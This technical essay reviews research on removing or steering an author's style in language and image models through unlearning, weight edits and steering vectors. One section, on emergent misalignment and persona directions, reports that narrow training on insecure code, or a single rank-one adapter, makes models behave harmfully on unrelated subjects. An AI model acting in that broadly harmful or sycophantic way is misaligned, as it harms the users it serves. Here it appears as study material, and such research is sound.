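Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures features such as sentence length, word length and the frequency of common words like "the" and "but". Scholars have long used these measurements to attribute anonymous texts. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces them with small language models. It trains a GPT-2 model from scratch on each author's books, leaving one book out, and measures how well the model predicts the missing book. Training stops once the loss falls to 3.0, so that the authors' models are comparable. If the method works, the model trained on the missing book's author should predict it best.

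Learned style representations turn a text into a vector, and training moves texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) reports that these vectors work much better than the older counts for attributing authorship, but that they also reflect features many authors share. It isn't possible to tell from a vector which features it has captured. A language model can describe the style in words, but its descriptions miss nuances and can include things that aren't in the text.

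A third approach is to have a language model judge how similar two texts are. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built a set of such judges called PSALM. They argue that European copyright law can protect an author's expressive choices as well as the exact words, and that tests for copying miss those choices. For writing style, the judge compares vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, organisation and tone. Vocabulary and sentence structure count for 20 to 25 per cent each, and tone for about 5 per cent. The judge chooses one of five verdicts, from "clearly different or opposite" to near-identical, with scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

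PSALM compares one passage with one other passage, while the first two methods can draw on everything an author wrote. An author's passages can differ a good deal in rhythm and tone, so a model could write convincingly like Hemingway and still score low against one particular page.

### How evidence of a style adds up

Suppose that one language model is trained only on Hemingway and another on a broad mix of writers. For each token of a new story, a researcher takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the Hemingway model assigns to it and subtracts the logarithm of the other model's probability. If the story resembles Hemingway's work, the difference is positive on average. A hypothetical average of 0.02 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, would mean that the Hemingway model typically makes the actual token about 2 per cent more probable.

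These differences add up over the text. If both sources seemed equally likely beforehand,

odds in favour of Hemingway = e^(number of tokens × average difference)

| Average difference per token | Tokens | Total | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 500 | 10 nats | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.004 nats | 500 | 2 nats | about 7 to 1 |
| 0.004 nats | 2,500 | 10 nats | about 22,000 to 1 |

An unlearning method that removed four fifths of the style would move the model from the first row to the second. The method might pass a test on 500-token passages, but the odds would return to their original level in a story five times as long.

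The totals are averages, and individual stories vary. When the differences at each token are small, a story's total typically differs from the average by about the square root of twice that average. If the average is 10 nats, the typical difference is about 4.5, so nearly every story's total still favors Hemingway. If the average is 2 nats, the typical difference is also 2, and roughly one story in six has a total that favors the alternative. Testing a handful of short passages would therefore give little information about how much of the style was left.

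A fact is concentrated in far fewer tokens. An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 1 to 90 per cent raises its log-probability by 4.5 nats at a single token, as much as 225 tokens of the imagined style. This concentration also affects unlearning objectives that score whole passages. With β = 1, NPO has almost no further effect on a passage once it is a hundred times less probable than before. For a 500-token passage, that takes an average fall of 0.009 nats per token, and making one distinctive name unlikely could be enough.

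The calculation describes what a statistician could detect, which is more than most readers would notice. Removing four fifths of a style might satisfy a publisher who wants to stop convincing imitations, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the author's work.

### Why a fact edit has nothing to hold on to

A prompt can elicit Hemingway's style without naming him, so an editing method such as ROME may have no subject token to work from. Even when the prompt does name him, the name is only the first cue. After a few sentences, the model is also continuing its own prose, which cues the style too.

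A style also has no single key, because it affects the choice of words at nearly every position. The keys at those positions are those of ordinary text, which ROME and AlphaEdit try to protect. The better such an edit protects ordinary text, the less it can change style. Adding the same small vector to the residual stream at every position would need no key, but it would affect everything the model writes.

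There is also no single correct probability for each next word. After "The rain", one model might give "fell" a probability of 20 per cent and another 18 per cent, and neither is wrong. To remove Hemingway's style, an editor would need to know the probabilities that a model that had never been trained on Hemingway would give at every position. Eldan and Russinovich estimated such probabilities for Harry Potter by replacing the books' invented names with generic ones, but a trait like short sentences has no such names to replace.

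Finally, authors share stylistic features. Many reporters write short declarative sentences, and presumably the same weights produce such sentences in each reporter's style. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024) looked for neurons tied to particular styles, in order to rewrite text from one style into another. About 95 per cent of the neurons it found for the original style were also among those it found for the new one. Switching off neurons for the original style made words in the new style more likely, but the sentences became less fluent. The overlap is in which neurons are active, so it is only indirect evidence about the weights.

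Because the features are shared, a user can ask for them one by one. Kim and Jurgens collected 1,010 instructions such as "Use short, punchy words" and had three language models answer questions while following up to ten of them at a time. They used the 1.8 million answers to train a decoder that converts a text's style vector back into instructions. Text that a model wrote from the decoder's instructions was closer in style to human-written examples than text from a model prompted directly with the example. The distance between the style vectors was about 26 per cent smaller.

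Removing the link between Hemingway's name and his style is therefore a smaller task than removing the ability to write that way. An edit might remove the link and leave the ability intact. To prevent every imitation, an edit would have to stop the model from following ordinary instructions about sentence length and vocabulary, which would make the model write worse on every subject.

### An experiment with Dutch authors

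Scharrenberg and Sun used PSALM to test whether unlearning reduces how closely a model's output resembles particular works. They took passages of about 200 to 800 tokens from roughly three works by each of eleven pre-1900 Dutch authors. For each passage, a language model wrote a request for a scene "in the style of" the work or author, mentioning its characters, setting or events. This gave about 500 pairs. Because the small model they were training struggled with historical Dutch, they used machine translations into modern Dutch and English.

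The experiment had three stages:

1. They measured how closely the original model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, resembled the passages.
2. They fine-tuned it on all the pairs, with a separate model for each language.
3. They used NPO to unlearn about 130 pairs while keeping about 350. For some authors, the forget set contained all the works in the collection, and for others only certain books.

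Both kinds of training used LoRA at rank 32 on the attention and MLP matrices in every layer. GPT-5-nano acted as the judge.

On the forget set, exact copying fell from nearly every answer to none. The first two score columns in the table average the judges' scores for writing style and narrative voice, which includes point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. After NPO, the forget-set scores are approximate ranges, and the scores for the kept works list writing style first, then narrative voice.

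| Works | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, to be forgotten | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Dutch, to be forgotten | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.25–0.35 |
| English, to be kept | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Dutch, to be kept | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.92 |

On the forget set, NPO reversed roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the increase in English and 70 to 80 per cent in Dutch, a large effect for a method that supposedly deals only with exact text. But it also lowered the English writing-style score for works the model was meant to keep from 0.99 to 0.82, and the share of answers that copied those works exactly fell from 100 to 55 per cent. In Dutch, the changes in style on the kept works were not statistically significant.

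Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning made the model adopt the authors' style and that unlearning did not fully remove it. The first claim is hard to establish from these scores, because nearly all of the fine-tuned model's answers were exact or near-exact copies of the passages. A judge comparing a passage with a copy of itself has to rate the styles as nearly identical, so a score of 1.00 doesn't show that the model could apply the style to a new subject. They also conclude that similarity stays high when there is little exact overlap, but the style scores were low on the forget set, where exact copying had stopped.

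The evidence for a residue is the difference between 0.25–0.35 after NPO and 0.18 or 0.08 before training, but this difference could have other explanations. The same few translation models rendered all eleven authors, and Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that the translators may have imposed their own habits. If so, the kept works would have continued to teach the model those habits while NPO was removing others. Where only some of an author's books were in the forget set, the rest would also have preserved the author's own style, as they should.

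The prompts may also affect the scores. In one place, Scharrenberg and Sun state that the untrained models received abstract scenarios, while the later models received the detailed requests used in training. Elsewhere, they say they compared untrained and fine-tuned models on identical prompts. If the untrained models received vaguer requests, their scores would be too low for a fair comparison. Scores also vary with the choice of passages. The untrained Dutch model scored 0.08 on the works to be forgotten and 0.23 on those to be kept, although it had trained on neither set. Much of the supposed residue is about the same size as that difference.

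A model fine-tuned only on the kept works would have been a better reference. It would have learned the translators' habits and the remaining books by the same authors, but not the forget set. All the fine-tuning took about four GPU-hours, so training this reference would have needed little compute.

Scharrenberg and Sun report that their tests could not establish equivalence between the unlearned models and the untrained ones. However, the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on the works to be kept, so it cannot show how close the unlearned models came to their untrained state. Failing to establish equivalence also does not show that the models differ.

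The judge's scores are another source of uncertainty. Scharrenberg and Sun checked their judges on 50 pairs of texts designed to have a known degree of similarity, running each pair five times. In 237 of the 250 runs, the score was within 0.2 of the intended one. This shows that the judge applies its instructions consistently, but as they point out, no lawyer or literary scholar checked whether the scores match human judgement. A mean of 0.3 is also ambiguous, because every answer might be "somewhat different", or three in ten might be near-identical and the rest unrelated. Some forget-set answers remained very similar to the source, especially in their characters and fictional world, which are content rather than style.

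The experiment still shows that suppressing copied passages can also remove most of the measured resemblance in style. It doesn't test whether a style resists a small edit, because the LoRA matrices covered every layer and there was no localised edit for comparison. The model had also learned these works in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas Hemingway's influence on a large model comes from many sources in pretraining and may be harder to remove.

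### Erasing painters from image generators

Researchers have tested the removal of style much more often in image generators, which draw pictures from a written prompt. An editor has an advantage there, because users usually name the artist. A text encoder converts a phrase such as "Van Gogh style" into vectors, and the generator's cross-attention layers use those vectors to guide the picture. One common approach edits a cross-attention matrix W. As Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, describe it, the editor looks for a new matrix W′ that minimises

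‖W′e − Wa‖² + the sum of ‖W′p − Wp‖² over the prompts to preserve

where e is the encoded phrase to erase, a is a neutral phrase such as "a painting", and p is a phrase whose effect should stay the same. This is a least-squares problem much like MEMIT's, and in some cases it too has an exact solution. The artist's name serves as the subject, and the neutral phrase supplies the new answer.

A very local change can weaken a style that depends on an artist's name in the prompt. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) switched off 30, 50 or 100 neurons in selected cross-attention layers. The artist's style faded as more neurons were switched off, but the quality of the pictures also fell.

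But the style often returns when the prompt only hints at the artist. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested eleven methods for erasing artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using Van Gogh, Monet, Hokusai and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. After they used one method to erase Van Gogh's style, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in that style.

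They scored each method with prompts that named the target and prompts that only hinted at it. When the prompt names the target, the score measures how closely captions of the pictures from before and after the edit match. When the prompt only hints at the target, the score compares the pictures themselves. Either score drops to zero if automatic checks still find the target, so higher is better. The table shows five of the methods. UCE and LocoEdit calculate their edits with an equation, ESD and SDD use gradient descent, and Receler trains small added components.

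| Method | Style, named | Style, hinted | Character, hinted | Celebrity, hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| LocoEdit | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ESD | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Receler | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SDD | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

All eleven methods scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named the artist. When the prompt hinted at the artist instead, ten scored between 0.18 and 0.42. The eleventh, SDD, scored higher only because it had badly damaged the generator, whose pictures no longer matched unrelated prompts. The other ten all scored higher on hints at characters, such as Pikachu, and at celebrities than on hints at styles. The equation-based edits had the same weakness as the slower methods, so how the change is calculated doesn't seem to be the main problem.

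These scores are not success rates, because a low score for a hinted style can mean either that the style came back or that the picture changed in some other way. Fuchi and Takagi also chose hints that had already produced the target in the original generator, and they tested only four artists, with five pictures per prompt. Their comparison still suggests that a style can be evoked in more ways than a character can. Fuchi and Takagi suspect that a character such as Pikachu is hard to evoke by description alone.

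Pham and colleagues attribute the weakness to training on a single phrase. When they trained on varied prompts instead, such as the same celebrity waving or smiling, most of the methods they tested erased the target more thoroughly and did less damage to related concepts. After one method, AP, had erased ten celebrities, adding noise to the process could bring them back. Varied prompts reduced AP's average resemblance score under this attack from 39.6 to 14.9 per cent. They helped less against hints, and after AP had erased the video-game character Mario, prompts that described him without his name still produced a score of 33.8 per cent, down from 38.1 before the change.

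For artistic styles, the training prompts varied the subject of the picture but always included the phrase "in the style of Kelly McKernan". Varying the subject should make the edit work for pictures of foxes as well as people. But the generator isn't trained on prompts that leave out the artist's name, which are the ones that bring styles back.

A similar edit to a language model might stop it from imitating Hemingway on request, yet a prompt about an old fisherman who has caught nothing for weeks might still produce prose in his style. The comparison is imperfect because a picture's style depends on vectors that a separate encoder produces from a short prompt, whereas a language model generates each word from the prompt and the text so far. An author's style in text could therefore be even harder to remove with an edit that targets the author's name.

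### Localised edits to prose style

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes a named author's style from a language model by changing a few weights or layers and then examines the model's free writing. A fair test would make edits of different sizes and compare the edited models with one that had never trained on the author's work. The models would also need to write long texts on many subjects, with and without the author's name in the prompt.

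The closest experiment is *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looked for neurons that are more active on literary text and switched them off. The model's style improved, although it should have got worse if these neurons produced literary prose. The paper offers three possible explanations. The neurons may push the model towards the formal, cautious prose that people associate with AI. They may restrict its choices, for instance by making short words less likely. Or they may detect literary features so that the model can avoid them.

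This experiment concerned literary quality in general, so it doesn't settle whether a local edit could remove one author's style. It does show that finding neurons that respond to a style is not enough to remove it. Causal tracing had a similar weakness with facts, but an editor could at least check each factual edit against a known answer.

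## Can a small weight change alter a trait in everything a model writes?

Switching off neurons that responded to literary text did not make a model's prose less literary. But a trait may depend on a direction that combines thousands of neurons. If so, a researcher could change the trait in text on every subject with an edit of the same rank as the one that makes a model write that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This possibility is the most serious objection to the view that weight edits suit short facts and not broad traits.

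The objection covers three different tasks: adding a trait, suppressing it, and removing one author's version of it while sparing similar authors. There is good evidence that a small weight change can do the first two, but none yet that it can do the third.

### Finding a direction from contrasting examples

The search starts from a plain description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for instance, defines a "passionate" persona partly by its vivid, enthusiastic language. The researcher asks a model the same questions under two instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. For each response x, h(x) is the average of the residual-stream vectors over the response's tokens at a chosen layer. The direction is the difference between the two groups:

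v = average of h(x) with the trait − average of h(x) without it

The sarcastic and plain responses answer the same questions, so subtracting one average from the other largely removes the subject matter. If the sarcastic responses average (3, 5) and the plain ones average (1, 5), then v is (3, 5) − (1, 5) = (2, 0), and whatever the second coordinate represents cancels out.

Steering adds αv, a scaled copy of the trait's direction v, to the residual stream while the model runs. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Chen and colleagues named these directions persona vectors in 2025 and demonstrated them on traits such as hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

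*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored the responses for each trait from 0 to 100, and a trait counted as steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. This was true of 28 traits in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Most of the others, such as empathy, already scored highly without steering. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most, and sarcasm was also steerable in both models.

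When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors to Qwen at once, some pairs of steerable traits each lost more than 20 points compared with steering the traits separately. This matters for literary style, which combines many traits. Failing to find a vector is weak evidence that none exists. In gpt-oss, the method found no vector for "evil" because the model would not write the examples the method needed, but a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model still worked.

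These tests only strengthened traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, could reduce sycophancy. The best role vector achieved 68 per cent of the reduction produced by a sycophancy-specific vector in a Gemma model, and 98 per cent in a Qwen model, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector. As with fact edits, controlling a behaviour from one place does not show that the model stores it there.

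Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the added vector.

### Turning a direction into a weight edit

To weaken a trait in the model itself, an editor can stop a weight matrix from writing along the trait's direction. Let u be v divided by its length, so that u has length 1. For any vector y, the part along u is u(uᵀy). Subtracting this part from every output of a matrix W gives

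Ŵ = (I − uuᵀ)W = W − u(uᵀW) = W − u(Wᵀu)ᵀ

The added matrix, −u(Wᵀu)ᵀ, has rank one, like a ROME edit. For k directions at right angles to one another, the added matrix has rank at most k.

For example, let u = (1, 0) and W = [2 1; 0 3]. Then Wᵀu = (2, 1) and

Ŵ = [0 0; 0 3]

The edit changes the value returned for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, 0), and the value for (0, 1) from (1, 3) to (0, 3). The value for (1, −2) stays at (0, −6) because it had no component along u.

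The row in a ROME edit comes from one subject's key, so the edit mainly affects inputs about that subject. The row in the projection edit, uᵀW, measures how much the matrix would write along u for any input. The projection edit therefore acts on every input that would produce the trait, whatever the subject, so it can target a style even though a style has no single key.

Editing one matrix is seldom enough. To keep the residual stream free of u, an editor has to apply the projection to every matrix and bias vector that writes to the stream, including the embeddings. In the standard design, this has the same effect as removing the u component at run time after every addition to the stream.

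Projecting out a direction u also removes its opposite, so if u points from long sentences to short ones, the edited matrix can no longer push the model towards either.

### Projecting toxicity out of GPT-2

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used projection to reduce toxic language. Their method, ProFS, starts from pairs of texts, one clean and one a machine-generated toxic counterpart. At each layer it edits, it takes four steps:

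1. Subtract the clean text's vector from the toxic text's vector, for every pair.
2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average clean vector.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences.
4. Project these directions out of the MLP output matrix.

The second step protects ordinary language, because the average vector corresponds to commas and words such as "the" and "and". Without it, toxicity fell further, but the model wrote nonsense and its perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9.

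In their main experiments, Uppaal and colleagues applied their edit, ProFS, to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They used 500 pairs of texts and removed two directions from each of the last ten layers. Each direction has 1,024 entries, so about 20,000 numbers determine the edit. They then gave the model prompts known to provoke toxic text and scored its output with a classifier. Average toxicity fell from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Training on the same number of pairs with Direct Preference Optimization reduced toxicity only to 37.6 per cent, but left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.8. With 50 pairs, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 30.6 per cent, while preference training reduced it only to 47.4 per cent.

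Toxification Reversal, which adjusts attention activations at run time, reached 27.9 per cent. The weight edit did about as well and needs no extra computation when the model runs.

The choice of layers made a large difference:

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
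| All 24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

Editing the early layers made the model more toxic, and editing every layer gave no benefit. The directions found in early layers probably represent something other than toxicity. In the later layers, the combined effect of the edits on word probabilities was close to the sum of their separate effects, so the result came from many small contributions. ProFS also calculates new directions at each layer, which fits Atil and colleagues' finding that the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer.

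Part of the effect may be only a change in vocabulary. When Uppaal and colleagues looked up which words the two GPT-2 directions favoured, they found mostly swear words. A toxicity classifier will rate a model that swears less as less toxic, even if the model is just as hostile.

ProFS also still worked with mislabelled data. When the researchers swapped the labels on half the pairs, it reduced toxicity to 28.2 per cent, while preference training raised it to 51.4 per cent. Swapping a pair's labels changes its difference t to −t, which leaves ttᵀ unchanged, and the decomposition depends only on the sum of ttᵀ over the pairs. The decomposition therefore does not identify which text in a pair is toxic. It finds the directions in which the two kinds of text differ, and the edit removes them.

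The edit suppressed a way of writing but left the model's knowledge of offensive language in place. After a similar edit, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral could still explain the history of a swear word and why slurs hurt people, which is useful in a model that has to discuss such words. ProFS also leaves the attention layers and the earlier MLP layers unchanged, so they can still represent toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues report no relearning test.

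### Adding a trait with a rank-one adapter

Rank-one LoRA adds a matrix baᵀ to a weight matrix, where b is a column vector and aᵀ is a row vector. For an input x, this adds b(aᵀx) to the weight matrix's output. Since aᵀx is a single number, the added term is always a multiple of b. If that number is about the same for every input, the adapter works like a constant steering vector built into the weights.

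Training often finds a solution of this kind, even at higher ranks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that trained LoRA layers added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. On most tasks, nearly all 40 vectors lay along one line. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rank-8 adapters in 18 models, where most of the improvement came from one constant vector per matrix. The adapters kept 83 per cent of their benefit when active only while the model read its input, but 12 per cent when active only while it wrote the answer.

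In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues tested how small an adapter can be. They trained models to choose risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to coax a user into saying "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about these habits, which the training had never described. The table shows the percentage of answers that reflected the habit.

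| Change to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-one adapter in one MLP output matrix | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One trained steering vector | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The rank-one adapter nearly matched the large one, though Bozoukov and colleagues reported results only from its best layer for each task. Its effect was narrow. The directions for gambling and insecure code were almost at right angles, and steering with one produced the other habit's answers at most 22 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a very small change can make a model describe one habit, but it doesn't show that such a change can alter the model's conduct generally.

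Emergent misalignment is better evidence of broad effects. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues reported that a single rank-one adapter can cause this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the spread to internal features that represent badly behaved characters, especially a "toxic persona" feature.

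In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features of this kind in open models. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to as much as 62 per cent in well-behaved models and returned it to near normal in misaligned ones. They also searched a sample of pretraining documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

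*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether such directions are necessary. Removing a small set of them from the activations during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to an unmodified model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

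A small change can have such a wide effect because the model already represents the trait after pretraining, and the adapter only has to strengthen it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions change most in early pretraining and continue to develop after that. The behavioural rules that models learned from training a few layers may also have built on existing representations.

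*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) gives a contrasting case, in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to learn multi-step procedures for travel tasks. Full fine-tuning produced changes with an average effective rank of 888, and the best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5 per cent of their energy, the sum of the squared singular values. These figures alone don't prove that a smaller change would fail, since nothing in full fine-tuning keeps its changes compact, but LoRA also failed to teach the procedures. Small changes seem better at bringing out an existing way of behaving than at teaching a detailed new one.

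A direction can also exist in a model without affecting what it writes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that a Qwen2.5 base model could contain the misalignment direction without coherently expressing it. So if a model behaves well after an edit that suppresses a trait, that is weak evidence that the edit removed the trait.

### Literary style along five directions

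Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, applied steering to five dimensions of literary style: classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. For each dimension, they took passages from classic books that show it strongly, such as Woolf's and Lawrence's novels for emotionality, and had GPT-4 rewrite them in neutral prose. They then used the average difference between the vectors for the originals and the rewrites as the direction for that dimension.

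The five directions were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87. Zhang, Gao and colleagues therefore separated out the shared component, which they call overall expressiveness, and the average similarity of the remaining parts fell to 0.27 in absolute value. The shared component may partly reflect the difference between human prose and GPT-4's, since GPT-4 wrote all the neutral versions.

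To imitate an author, the method measures where ten of the author's passages lie along these directions, then moves each token's vector towards that position as the model writes. The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with neutral versions of 590 passages from books by Burke, Orwell, Stevenson and Austen, none of which they had used to find the directions. GPT-4 rated the match with the author's style at 57.7 out of 100 on average, and human raters gave it 59.3.

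The best fixed-vector baseline scored 55.6 and 54.2. The researchers calculated its vector from all the books used to define the five dimensions, so it shifted every passage towards literary prose in general. Targeting a particular author therefore scored only 2 to 5 points higher than this general shift.

Some of the apparent imitation may also be copied text. In one example, with ornateness turned down, the model described a character as "friendly and gracious". With ornateness turned up, it wrote "She is all affability and condescension", which is a sentence from Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. The model had probably memorised parts of such a famous book, and copied sentences raise style scores, as they did with PSALM.

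This is evidence that steering can add a literary style to a model's output, though not that a weight edit can. Turning a dimension down also made passages plainer, but the researchers did not try to stop the model from imitating an author.

### Removing one author and sparing the others

None of these experiments removed one author's style and then checked whether the model could still write in the styles of similar authors. Removing one style while preserving similar ones would probably be hard, because projecting out one direction also shortens those close to it. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, projecting out one leaves the other with √(1 − c²) of its length. At 0.87, the average for the five original directions, only about half remains. A simple projection could not separate two authors whose directions were that similar.

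An editor could leave the shared component in place and project out only the distinctive part of the target's direction. At a similarity of 0.27, the other direction would keep 96 per cent of its length, but most of the target's style would also remain. If the five original directions had equal lengths and were all equally similar, the shared component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.87)/5, or about 90 per cent, of each one's squared length, and the edit would remove only the other 10 per cent.

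Individual authors can also be hard to separate on these dimensions of style. On the 100-point scales that Zhang, Gao and colleagues use, Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* differ by at most 4.2 points on any dimension. An edit along these five directions that changed how a model imitates Hemingway would almost certainly change how it imitates Ishiguro too.

More directions might separate the two. Kim and Jurgens sorted their style instructions into 26 categories and cite earlier work in which controlled changes of style shifted learned style vectors in consistent directions. But those vectors come from models trained to compare texts, and a model that writes text may not represent styles the same way.

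Projection also removes too much of the trait. It reduces the trait to zero, but a model never trained on Hemingway would still write some short sentences.
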